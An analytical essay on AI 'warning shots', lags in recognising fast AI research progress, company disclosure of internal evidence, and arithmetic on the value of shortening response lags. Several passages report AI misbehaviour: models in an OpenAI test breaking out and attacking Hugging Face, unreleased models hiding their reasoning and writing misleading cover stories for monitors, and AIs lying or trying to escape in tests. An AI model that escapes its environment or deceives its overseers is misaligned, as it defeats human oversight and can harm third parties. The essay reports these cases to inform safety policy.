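A single frightening event, which people who work on AI policy call a "warning shot", might speed up the escalation that Grace describes. On the EA Forum's topic page, the term means only a global catastrophe that makes people worried enough to reduce the risk of an even worse one, and lesser events are "warning signs". Most writers use the term more loosely, for any harmful or frightening event short of catastrophe that might move people to act.

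Early arguments about AI risk often assumed that AI would go from apparently harmless to unstoppable too quickly for a warning shot to occur. *Preparing for a warning shot* says this assumption is now weaker, partly because AI systems have turned out to be very good at some things and poor at others. Such a system can fail conspicuously before it is capable enough to take over.

Even a terrible event can fail to work as a warning. In 2026, a group of researchers who favor halting frontier AI development proposed eight criteria for judging whether an event works as one. The table applies them to a pandemic that someone causes with a pathogen AI helped design.

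| Criterion | What it requires | AI-assisted pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event could plausibly happen | Yes |
| Timely | It happens while prevention is still possible | Uncertain |
| Visceral | People feel its impact | Yes |
| Sudden | It comes as a moment, not a slow drift | Yes |
| Unexpected | It surprises the people whose minds must change | Yes |
| Attributed to AI | People believe that AI caused it | Probably not |
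| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development | Probably not |
| Response available | A worked-out policy already has advocates | Depends on earlier preparation |

Attribution is the biggest obstacle. Scientists still disagree about the origins of both COVID-19 and the 1918 influenza. Investigators of an AI-assisted attack would have to establish both that someone made the pathogen and that AI gave essential help. The AI company's records might show that help, but companies do not keep every conversation, and a filter that failed to block the request may also have failed to flag it for storage. The culprit could have split the work among several accounts and models, or used a downloaded model that no company monitors. Even a company that found evidence might prefer not to disclose it.

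Even a pandemic clearly linked to AI might not produce a backlash against AI. Researchers would probably use AI to design vaccines and track the outbreak, and companies could argue that the world needed better AI to defend itself. Governments might spend money on pandemic preparedness, which is sensible but does nothing about AI that escapes human control. A severe pandemic could also occupy officials for a year or more while AI research continued in data centers, so the event that served as a warning might also use up much of the safety window.

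The other criteria are harder to meet than they look. A technically serious event is not necessarily visceral. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside computer security remember it. In 2021 criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the southeastern United States. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company stopped the flow and drivers lined up for gasoline, so far more Americans noticed. A major change can also arrive too gradually to seem sudden. Drones that hunt people would once have seemed like a turning point, but they entered the war in Ukraine step by step, and the newest versions are reported as defense-industry news.

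### The Hugging Face incident

A serious breach in July 2026 was almost the reverse of the pandemic, with an obvious cause and little immediate harm. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the models hacked the systems surrounding the test, broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Observers called it the first real case of the loss of control that researchers had long worried about.

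The attack on Hugging Face was attributed only because the company responsible came forward. On July 16 Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an unusually automated attack, which it had reported to the police before it knew whose models were behind it. OpenAI disclosed its part on July 21. For those five days, the public knew about the attack but not that an AI company had lost control of its models. An attacker that wanted to hide its role could have made that period much longer.

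Many people called the incident a warning shot, and so did OpenAI, according to Muncaster (2026) in *OpenAI*. In September, CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"* covered it for a general audience, emphasizing how readily AI agents share what they learn with one another. The incident changed some minds. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* is by someone who had read about AI risk for years and found the arguments intellectually convincing as early as 2022, but who now took the danger seriously at a gut level for the first time. But people who had never heard of loss of control might have seen the incident as just another hack.

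*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues more generally that a disaster becomes a warning shot only for people who already understand what it would mean. If so, explaining the danger has to come before the event. The essay also argues against hoping for disasters, since the goal is to prevent them.

### Whether anyone would act

Nate Soares of MIRI argued that even a clear warning shot would change little, and he used the pandemic as a test. In early 2021 he urged people concerned about catastrophic risks to do whatever they could to improve governments' handling of biological dangers, as practice for AI. An obvious target was gain-of-function research, which includes experiments that make viruses deadlier or more contagious. Few scientists do it, the economic interests behind it are small, and the pandemic had just killed millions. By Soares's account, valiant efforts had achieved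 approximately nothing. He reasoned that if governments could not agree to ban this research then, they would not restrain AI, where the opposing economic interests are enormous and the case for expecting catastrophe is more abstract.

Yudkowsky and Soares repeat the argument in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say that gain-of-function research was continuing largely without restriction in August 2025, though they note that the US government seemed inclined to stop funding it. This weakens the claim that nothing happened, but a partial response after five years is still slow.

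Soares's critics replied that COVID is a single example and that governments can be competent at one thing while failing at another. Governments have phased out ozone-destroying gases, destroyed most of the world's chemical weapons and kept nuclear weapons to a small number of countries. A discouraging explanation for some of these successes is that governments find it easy to ban things nobody much wants. Industry had substitutes for the gases, and armies had better weapons than chemical ones. Nuclear weapons fit this explanation less well, because many states had reason to want them. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop their spread and could pressure their allies, whereas a limit on AI would have to bind the leading powers themselves.

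Others point out that far more people work on AI policy than on gain-of-function research, and that these people may become more senior and more skilled. Soares asked why such advisers should be so much more persuasive in 2041 than they were in 2021. If the window opens within the next year or two, they will not have that long to improve. A better reply is that a warning shot could help even if governments do not act. It could lead more researchers to study how to keep AI under control and make it easier for safety staff to get their methods adopted inside the companies. Those changes require fewer people's consent than a law does, so the agreement lag could be much shorter.

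The most direct challenge is *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, which uses the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident as its analogy instead of COVID. Nobody could conclusively link a single death to the partial meltdown, but opponents of nuclear power won rules so strict that new US plants became uneconomic. The essay attributes the difference to blame. People see pandemics as natural, so they are angry at no one in particular, but after a technological accident they have a company to punish. It argues that if a large technology company's AI killed people on the scale of COVID, the public would demand severe limits, however clumsy, and politicians would compete to supply them.

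This argument is persuasive about the public mood after a very large disaster with an obvious culprit, but less so about whether such a disaster will happen. According to the essay itself, an AI capable of causing one would probably not stop short of killing everyone. One reader accepted that a large disaster would bring strong regulation, but thought weaker AI systems were more likely to cause small disasters, which would not. Another imagined a nuclear warhead exploding in a city, with some experts blaming an AI and others blaming terrorists, human hackers or an accident. In this scenario, the story has left the news by the time the evidence points fairly clearly to AI.

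Severe limits might also miss the danger. The regulations that stopped new nuclear power plants left weapons programs alone, and similar rules for AI could keep powerful chips from the public while the leading companies continued their work. Hastily written rules might outlaw some of the research that would make AI safer, and a year lost to the wrong restriction would be hard to recover.

Both optimists and pessimists compare the response to AI with the response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* expects a similar mixture of waste and real power to the one that produced a war in the wrong country and a new Department of Homeland Security. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq because some officials already wanted to and the attacks gave them the chance. On either reading, what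 governments do after a shock depends heavily on what people inside them had already prepared. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* allows that a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence in the same way, if enough officials were ready to propose one.

*Warning shots a theory* (2026) argues that no one has to wait for a disaster. Concern about AI has grown very fast since the start of 2026, and smaller events like the Hugging Face incident, along with deliberate public statements, may be enough. The essay adds that politicians could often leave other dangers until after the first disaster because their own lives were not at stake, whereas a single AI accident might kill them too. Its best example is nuclear weapons, whose power governments grasped before anyone had detonated one. But the US government responded to that early recognition by mobilizing to build the bomb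 as fast as it could. After the war, Washington and Moscow both said they wanted complete disarmament but never agreed on the details.

### No signal, or no response

The claim that no alarm will sound may mean that no convincing signal will come, or that a signal will come and people will fail to act on it. The first failure lengthens the recognition lag, and the second lengthens the mobilization lag.

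The recognition lag continues if AI research speeds up inside a company that tells nobody, or if an AI system starts a pandemic and nobody traces it back. Better measurement and disclosure would shorten this lag. They would have helped little with gain-of-function research, because governments already knew about the danger but did not agree on a ban. An official who wanted to speed up agreement would need allies and a draft policy more than another report.

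Recent experience gives more support to the fear that people will not act. Yudkowsky and Soares report that around 2010, people sometimes argued that the world would surely take notice if an AI ever lied to its creators or tried to escape. AI systems have since done both in tests, and the usual response was indifference. People could explain each case innocently, because the test was artificial, the behavior was rare, or the model might have been playing a role. By the time a slightly worse case appeared, they were used to such behavior. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that this may be how things normally go, since an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. The reaction to the Hugging Face incident suggests that indifference is not inevitable, though a change in how some people feel is still far from having inspectors on site.

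Some delays fall between the two failures. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* raises the concern that political groups now get their news from such different sources that they live in different realities. An event might then convince millions of people in each group that AI is dangerous, while leaving them unsure whether the other group had heard of it. Their recognition lags would be over, but they would still lack common knowledge. A legislator who privately believes METR's figures but cannot tell whether her colleagues do is in much the same position as the student watching the smoke. She could ask them, as Grace would expect her to, but in a legislature of several hundred people that would take many conversations.

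## What AI companies can see first and when others learn of it

A legislator who read METR's figures in November 2026 knew more about the speed of Anthropic's research than almost anyone outside the company had known a month earlier. METR got those figures because Anthropic invited it in. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, point out that details about AI and its risks have come mainly from the companies, which the Trump administration has encouraged to police themselves.

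A company's researchers can use a new model as soon as it works, and they notice when an experiment that used to take a week takes a day. Outsiders usually first see the model when the company chooses to release it. In *AI 2027*, the leading company is so far ahead that it keeps its best systems to itself and sells products only slightly better than its rivals'. When Cotra raised this possibility in the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin said everyone else could lose six months or a year of warning.

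### Models that outsiders have not seen

Part of that scenario has already happened. Mills (2026) reported in the November 24 Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some of the most advanced hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. Some think the problem is fixable, and others want training to stop.

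The article relies on anonymous sources and gives no measurements, so readers cannot tell how far ahead the unreleased models are. But other evidence supports its main claim. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic denied the article's account. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

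Staff at both companies are also debating whether to reserve future models for internal use. That might keep dangerous systems away from criminals, but it would lengthen everyone else's recognition lag, because outsiders learn most about a model when they can use it.

People inside an AI company do not all recognize a danger at the same time. Several employees told Mills that executives were out of touch with how severe the risks had become. If a model hides its reasoning, the whole staff could miss the danger.

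Cotra thinks news of an intelligence explosion might well leak, but she doubts that rumors from San Francisco parties could influence policy in Washington, London or Brussels the way official, undisputed information can. The Axios article is stronger evidence than a rumor, but officials would still have trouble using it to justify a costly order.

### Benchmark scores

Cotra places the evidence a company could share on a spectrum, with benchmark scores at the easiest to produce and least informative end. A company can have these scores long before it releases a model, but a benchmark stops measuring progress once models approach the maximum score. CORE-Bench, for example, tests whether an AI can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test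 fifteen months later. The same essay reports that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours on METR's test of long tasks, near the upper end of what METR could measure without writing new tasks. Stanford HAI (2026), a university institute that tracks AI each year, found that tests meant to stay difficult for years now saturate in months.

Once AI systems score close to 100 percent on a benchmark, their scores cannot show a further speed-up in research. Researchers then write a harder test, and the same problem recurs when scores on that test near 100 percent. Cotra would not conclude that an AI could take over the world even if it got full marks on every benchmark that existed in October 2025, so she doubts that scores alone will lead anyone to sound an alarm. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) adds that most benchmarks cover software engineering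 and leave out other parts of research, such as deciding which ideas are worth trying.

Combining many benchmarks into an index partly avoids the ceiling, but the index takes time to show a change in trend. The research group Epoch AI found that, starting in April 2024, the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast as before. Its analysis used data up to at least November 2025, about nineteen months later. Earlier judgments are much less certain. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reviewed the public evidence after Anthropic released Mythos and judged it "too early to tell". Mythos was a single data point, and an unusually large increase in training compute might have explained it.

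Companies have an even earlier measure in pretraining loss, which shows how well a raw model has learned to predict text, before later training teaches it to solve science problems or write code. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not measure anything the model gains from later training, which now accounts for much of the model's usefulness as a researcher.

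### How fast staff feel they are working

A company can ask its employees at any time how much AI speeds up their work. According to the website tokenfeed, Anthropic surveyed 130 of its employees and they estimated a speedup of about fourfold, though the company believed the true figure was somewhat lower.

Even an accurate answer would be hard to interpret, because making researchers four times as productive does not make AI improve four times as fast. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a productivity uplift roughly ten times what it had observed. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and guesses that a fivefold speed-up of researchers' work would be enough. A company whose staff were four times as productive would therefore be close to the level needed to double the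 pace by Redwood's estimate, but far below it by Anthropic's.

The answers may also be inaccurate. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on in its February risk report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticized the sample size, the coarseness of the questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. It also cited its own earlier research showing how badly people can misjudge AI's effect on their work.

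### METR's trials of software developers

That research included a randomized trial in 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on, splitting large jobs into pieces of an hour or two. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent. Afterward they believed it had saved them 20 percent, but the tasks took 19 percent longer with AI.

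The confidence interval ran from 2 to 39 percent longer, so the slowdown could have been small. The gap between perceived and measured speed matters more to anyone relying on staff surveys. The tools have improved greatly since early 2025, but nothing suggests that people have become better at judging their own speed.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones working on more than 800 tasks, and reported the results in February (METR 2026). This time the original group took about 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new recruits took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger, because the people and tasks that AI helped most were missing from the data. More programmers now refused to take part if it meant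 doing half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do by hand. One said that some jobs would take 20 hours by hand but could be finished in 2 with AI. Another completed none of the tasks for which METR had ruled out AI.

It was also unclear how many hours to count for each task, because programmers who ran several AI agents at once worked on something else while they waited. METR decided to redesign the study.

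A randomized trial is much more convincing than a survey, but it takes months to run and needs people who are willing to work without AI. They become harder to find as AI becomes more useful, so such trials may become unworkable just as the window opens. Cotra suggested that companies could run trials on their own staff by giving a new model to some teams earlier than others. Nobody would have to give up tools they already had, but the company would have to accept some teams using an older model for a while.

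### Who writes and reviews the code

Companies can automatically track how much of their code AI writes each week. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This figure is weak evidence of faster research. Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 percent of the code, because AI lets people produce large amounts of low-value code with little effort.

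The volume of code may be more informative than AI's share of it. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as they had from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' productivity, provided that each line was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree, and Anthropic acknowledged that "eightfold" almost certainly overstates the gain.

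Cotra would rather know what fraction of code changes AI both mostly writes and mostly reviews. Research can go only so fast while people have to approve everything, so a rise in this fraction would show that a company was removing that limit and how much it trusted its models. The Next Web reports that human review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic because Claude produces so much code. This gives Anthropic's managers a strong reason to have AI do the reviewing too. The fraction rises later than the share of code AI writes, but it is harder to dismiss as boasting.

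### Anthropic's 26 percent estimate

In September 2026 Anthropic tried to measure research as a whole, not just code. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI R&D the company's AI does, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

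A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic measured AI's role in its internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree with 378 categories at its finest level. Claude investigated how people carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then rated the degree of automation from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full automation. Work at AL4, which people only supervise, made up 26 percent of the total. None of the work reached AL5, but AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of it.

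Claude both gathered the evidence and graded it, so the grading could easily fail to catch what Claude missed while gathering. A model might also overrate work by models like itself. The rise since February is better evidence than the August level, provided Anthropic rated both months in the same way, because a constant bias would affect both figures. Outsiders could read the August figure by the middle of September, a much shorter delay than Epoch AI needed to detect the 2024 change of pace.

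Each week, Anthropic's monitoring system flagged about 100,000 transcripts of AI agents' work for further checks, and about 50 of these went to a person.

### Observed research output

The strongest evidence would be researchers making discoveries faster than before. Cotra calls this "a very late but also very clear signal" and says a company that sees it should definitely sound the alarm. It comes last because the company must first make enough discoveries to rule out a lucky month.

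METR's assessment at Anthropic is the closest thing to such evidence that outsiders have seen, but it was less clear than Cotra hoped. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent messier work. Still, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

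Anthropic had seen signs of this months earlier. Its public risk report in August said that AI was making research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported at the time. Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below a factor of two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

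METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on November 5, so the public waited sixteen weeks to learn of this possibility, even though Anthropic cooperated throughout the review. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from August 12 to October 29.

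### How much delay a report adds

Cotra would like companies to publish their best internal benchmark scores every three months, whether or not they have released a new model. If a company's research suddenly sped up on a random day in a 13-week quarter, and the company reported on the last day, the public would learn of it up to 13 weeks later, and six and a half weeks later on average. Analyzing the scores would add to this delay.

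One high score could be a fluke, so readers may also wait for a second report before they believe the first, which would add another quarter to the delay.

| When the company reports | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| Every month | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| Every quarter | 6.5 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Every quarter, and readers wait for a second report | 19.5 weeks | 26 weeks |
| Only when it releases a model | up to the company | no limit |

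Two state laws set much shorter deadlines, but for reporting critical safety incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives companies 15 days from discovering an incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. The average wait for a quarterly report is three times California's limit and fifteen times New York's. This comparison makes the laws look slightly faster than they are, because their deadlines run from when the company recognizes the incident, while the quarterly figures count from the change itself.

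The main limitation is what counts as an incident. SB 53's definition includes a loss of control that injures or kills someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. AI research could double in speed without either of these happening. Neither law requires a company to report how much of its research AI does, how fast its models are improving or how its unreleased models score on benchmarks.

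SB 53 does require large developers to send California's emergency services office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. The summaries are due every three months by default, so the delays in the table apply here too. If a company underestimates its own acceleration, the summary it sends the state will contain the same mistake.

### Telling the public or only the government

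Companies object most to sharing the most useful evidence. Cotra says the rate at which a company finds better algorithms is sensitive, while benchmark scores are much less so. Rivals will try to find out why a company looks fast and copy it, and investors may lose confidence if it looks slow. She would also like companies to report their worst safety incidents, such as a model lying about something important and covering up the logs, which would embarrass them.

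METR reports that Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." The redactions also protect the company's commercial lead, but there is a real safety argument for them. If every rival learned how to automate its research from the published evidence, the public would learn of the danger sooner but have less time to deal with it.

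One compromise is for companies to report in confidence. Wiblin once worked at Australia's Productivity Commission, which can demand almost any document from any company in the country but rarely does. He suggested that AI companies might be more willing to share data with officials who specialized in reading it and could keep it secret. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. They would start with data such as how often companies let AI make high-stakes decisions, how often AI systems subvert the research process, and how companies divide their computing power. Cotra had also considered pooling the data, but there are so few leading companies that people could guess which numbers belonged to which company.

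She thinks telling only the government is better than telling nobody but much worse than telling everyone. An agency with 10 or even 50 people on the task would struggle to interpret unfamiliar evidence quickly, and then to get anyone to listen. She compares sounding the alarm to the weeks of public argument that followed Joe Biden's disastrous 2024 debate performance and ended with him leaving the presidential race. A small group with official authority could hardly have brought that about. Publication also lets skeptics examine the evidence. If it changed the mind of Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for doubting such scenarios, that would persuade people no government agency could. Only publication can create the common knowledge that gets many people to act together.

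Cotra's case is strongest for responses that need wide consent, such as a law. If an official already had the power to halt a training run, a confidential warning might be enough, and it could arrive before the company decided what it was willing to publish.

Much of the conflict goes away if companies publish how fast they are moving and keep the methods private. METR could freely share its main conclusions about Anthropic even though most of its best evidence remained secret. Outsiders then had to take METR's judgment largely on trust, which is a drawback when the judgment is this uncertain. Companies have also become more open about some numbers they used to guard. OpenAI published its pretraining loss over time in November 2026, and Kaplan published Anthropic's in response in December, remarking that companies rarely share such data.

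All of this was voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also let METR test internal models for its first *Frontier Risk Report*. Each company could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but none could edit the findings. A company with a secret lead would have the most to lose from taking part, and it is not obliged to do so.

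## What a fixed lag does to a short window

If an AI company reports its progress every quarter, the public may wait up to three months to hear of a sudden speed-up. That is an eighth of a two-year window but half of a six-month one. This contrast is behind the case for triggers, which are observable conditions, fixed beforehand, that set off responses also fixed beforehand. The full argument has five premises:

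1. The window opens before the people who must respond recognize it.
2. The response lag does not shrink just because the window is shorter.
3. The window may be short.
4. Losing a month does more harm when few months are left.
5. Triggers can shorten the lag at an acceptable cost.

If all five are true, setting triggers in advance is worthwhile, and more so the shorter the window is likely to be.

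METR's work at Anthropic supports the claim that recognition comes late, since outsiders read about the faster trend roughly a year after it seems to have begun. Many forecasters expect a window of about a year, though others dispute this. Whether the lag is fixed depends on how institutions behave in emergencies, and the downside of triggers depends partly on how often they go off by mistake. Simple arithmetic does not support the fourth premise, even though the premise sounds obvious.

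The lags, window lengths and task lengths in the calculations below are round numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow, not estimates.

### Usable time and the share lost

Let W be the length of the window in months if nobody responds, and L the response lag. The usable time is U = max(0, W − L), so a lag that outlasts the window leaves none. The share of the window lost is L/W, capped at 1.

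Suppose the lag is five months, as it easily could be at an ordinary, well-run organization. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra described how Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the foundation where she then worked, approved grants. A junior employee persuaded a manager, who persuaded someone more senior, through two to four layers. If the foundation suddenly needed to spend a billion dollars on AI labor for safety research, it would not leave that decision to a junior employee, so it might first have to invent a new process. Wiblin said that if he ran such a foundation, he could imagine "dithering for a long time" for fear of spending $10 billion on a false alarm.

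Now suppose that preparation cuts the lag from five months to three.

| Window (months) | Share lost with a 5-month lag | Usable time with a 5-month lag | Usable time with a 3-month lag | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 21% | 19 | 21 | 2 |
| 12 | 42% | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| 6 | 83% | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Cutting the lag from five months to three never gains more months in a short window than in a long one, even though the five-month lag takes up all of the shortest window and only a fifth of the longest. The cut gains two months in each of the three longer windows but only one in the four-month window, where the first month saved just brings the lag down to the length of the window. A window of three months or less would gain nothing.

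The cut gives people two extra months in both windows. Percentages hide this, because the usable time triples in the six-month window but grows by only about a tenth in the two-year window. Cutting the lag is still useful in any window longer than the new lag, but the argument so far gives someone who expects a short window no more reason to set triggers than someone who expects a long one.

The formula also assumes that nobody does anything useful during the lag. If companies were already doing safety work at half the eventual rate, cutting the lag by two months would gain only one month of work at the full rate. Cotra fears the existing effort will be far smaller than that. She told 80,000 Hours that a company with AI labor equivalent to 100,000 very capable people might assign only 100 of them to safety. She would like companies to raise the share steadily as their models improve, rather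 than make a huge jump at the end. Counting calendar months also ignores the possibility that AI labor will make later months more productive than early ones.

### Why a month might be worth more in a short window

The argument depends on diminishing returns to time. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued that people should, other things being equal, prefer to work on risks that might arrive early. One of his reasons was that each extra unit of work tends to achieve less than the one before. A risk that arrives early leaves less time to work on it, so an extra unit achieves more.

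Researchers who start late can still try their best ideas first, so they lose the work they would have done last. With a five-month lag in a two-year window, they lose their twentieth through twenty-fourth months of work, when they might have only less promising ideas left. With the same lag in a six-month window, they lose everything after the first month of work.

One simple assumption is that the value of usable time rises with its logarithm, so that every doubling is worth the same amount. The gain from shortening the lag slightly is proportional to 1/(W − L). With a five-month lag, that is 1/19 in the two-year window, 1/7 in the one-year window and 1 in the six-month window. A day saved is worth nineteen times as much in the six-month window as in the two-year one, and the full two-month cut is worth about eleven times as much. The formula fails in the four-month window, where it gives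 infinite value to the change from no usable time to one month.

Cotton-Barratt's series of posts on how to prioritize research gives some support for using a logarithm. It argues that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the expected benefits of working on it should often rise roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* shows that this pattern follows if a problem stays equally important and equally tractable however much people have already spent on it. This is a general assumption, and AI safety may or may not satisfy it.

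In that derivation, "resources" means everything people have ever spent on the problem, and researchers were working on AI safety long before any window opened. Suppose their earlier work equals 24 months of work at the window's pace. The gain from a slightly shorter lag is then proportional to 1/(24 + W − L), which is 1/25 in the six-month window and 1/43 in the two-year window. A day saved in the six-month window is therefore less than twice as valuable as a day saved in the two-year window, rather than nineteen times as valuable. The nineteenfold difference depends on leaving out the work done before the window opened.

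*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives a reason to treat it that way. Until AGI exists, safety researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once they can study AGI itself, Bostrom expects very rapid progress for weeks to months, fast progress for about another year, slower progress for several years, and very slow progress after that. If the very rapid phase lasted three months, cutting the lag from five months to three would add two months of very rapid progress in the six-month window. In the two-year window, the two extra months would fall in the slower phase.

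These phases are assumptions, and Bostrom applies them to a deliberate pause before deployment, when researchers can keep studying the same system. During an intelligence explosion, the systems would keep changing. Each new model might bring new problems, some of them easy, so the twentieth month of work could achieve as much as the second. Returns would then diminish less, and there would be less reason to think that speed matters more in short windows.

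*Slowing AI* makes the broader claim that, roughly, time near the end is more valuable than time before it, though it says the size of the difference is unclear. Time near the end is worth more because people will know more about what the critical models look like, and governments and companies will be readier to act. Even if the claim is true, it is a reason to avoid wasting months in any window, not just a short one.

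### Work that takes a minimum time

Some work achieves nothing until it is finished. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* uses a simplified model in which a problem stays entirely unsolved until people put in a threshold amount of effort, which solves it completely.

Suppose the essential safety work takes at least four months (T = 4). With a five-month lag, it can succeed only if the window is at least nine months long. Cutting the lag to three months lowers that minimum to seven months, so the cut matters only for windows of at least seven months but less than nine. It makes no difference to any of the windows in the table, because with either lag the work succeeds in the two longer ones and fails in the two shorter ones.

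Daniel Kokotajlo believes the real minimum is much longer. In a July 2026 interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), he said that making superintelligence safe would probably take more than a year. A capable AI with the wrong goals might conceal them until it no longer needed to, so researchers could not rely on quick trial and error. He also expects that developers would have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and perhaps restart some training runs with a different design. The safety measures might slow training too.

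If the work took 13 months, cutting the lag from five months to three would matter only for windows from 16 months up to just under 18. In a one-year window, people couldn't finish the work even if they responded on the first day. Someone who agrees with Kokotajlo and expects a one-year window should care much more about lengthening it than about responding faster.

Safety work consists of many tasks, though, and some are much shorter than others. A team might fix a serious software flaw in a week. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that people in crunch time should focus on things they can do quickly. Projects that inherently take a long time, such as stockpiling vaccines and protective equipment, are better started beforehand. Because tasks vary in length, almost any extra month lets people finish something, even if it isn't the most important task.

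Uncertainty about the length of a single task smooths the threshold in a similar way. Suppose the minimum time the task needs could be anywhere from 1 to 32 months, and is as likely to fall between 1 and 2 as between 2 and 4, 4 and 8, and so on. That range contains five doublings, so each doubling of usable time within it adds 20 percentage points to the chance of success. This uncertainty therefore produces the same logarithmic rule.

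The rule changes if people know that part of the work will take a certain time. The Global Priorities Project, which published the article on unknown difficulty, gives the example of a problem that combines a very uncertain task with a repetitive, predictable one. The total time can't be less than the predictable part takes. Safety work might include a fixed program of tests that takes four months however well everything else goes. The table shows how much the cut from five months to three adds to the chance of success, for a minimum of 1 to 32 months and for one of 4 to 32 months, again spread evenly over the doublings.

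| Window (months) | Added chance if the work takes 1 to 32 months | Added chance if the work takes 4 to 32 months |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 3 points | 5 points |
| 12 | 7 points | 12 points |
| 6 | 32 points | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

If the work might take as little as a month, the six-month window gains by far the most. If the work takes at least four months, the six-month window gains nothing and the one-year window gains the most. The four-month window gains nothing in either case, because one usable month is never enough. A lost month does more harm when less time is available, provided there is still enough time to finish something.

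### When nobody knows how long the window is

People have to decide whether to shorten the lag before they know how long the window will be. But they can calculate the expected usable time by averaging the usable time across possible window lengths, weighted by how likely each length is.

Cutting the lag L by one day adds a day of usable time if the window W is longer than the lag, and nothing if it is shorter. A small cut in L therefore raises the expected usable time by the size of the cut multiplied by the probability that W is greater than L.

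Suppose windows of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months are equally likely. A five-month lag leaves 0, 1, 7 and 19 usable months, an average of 6.75. A three-month lag leaves 0, 3, 9 and 21, an average of 8.25. Cutting the lag by two months adds an average of 1.5 usable months, which is two months multiplied by the three-quarters chance that the window is longer than the lag.

Cutting the lag from three months to one would raise the average by a full two months, to 10.25, because people could then use part of the three-month window too. Removing the last months of lag helps more than removing the first, although it may also be hardest.

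Someone who becomes more worried about short windows should expect to gain fewer months from the cut. If a second three-month window replaces the 24-month one in the list, the cut raises the average only from 2 months to 3, and in half of the cases the response still arrives too late to help.
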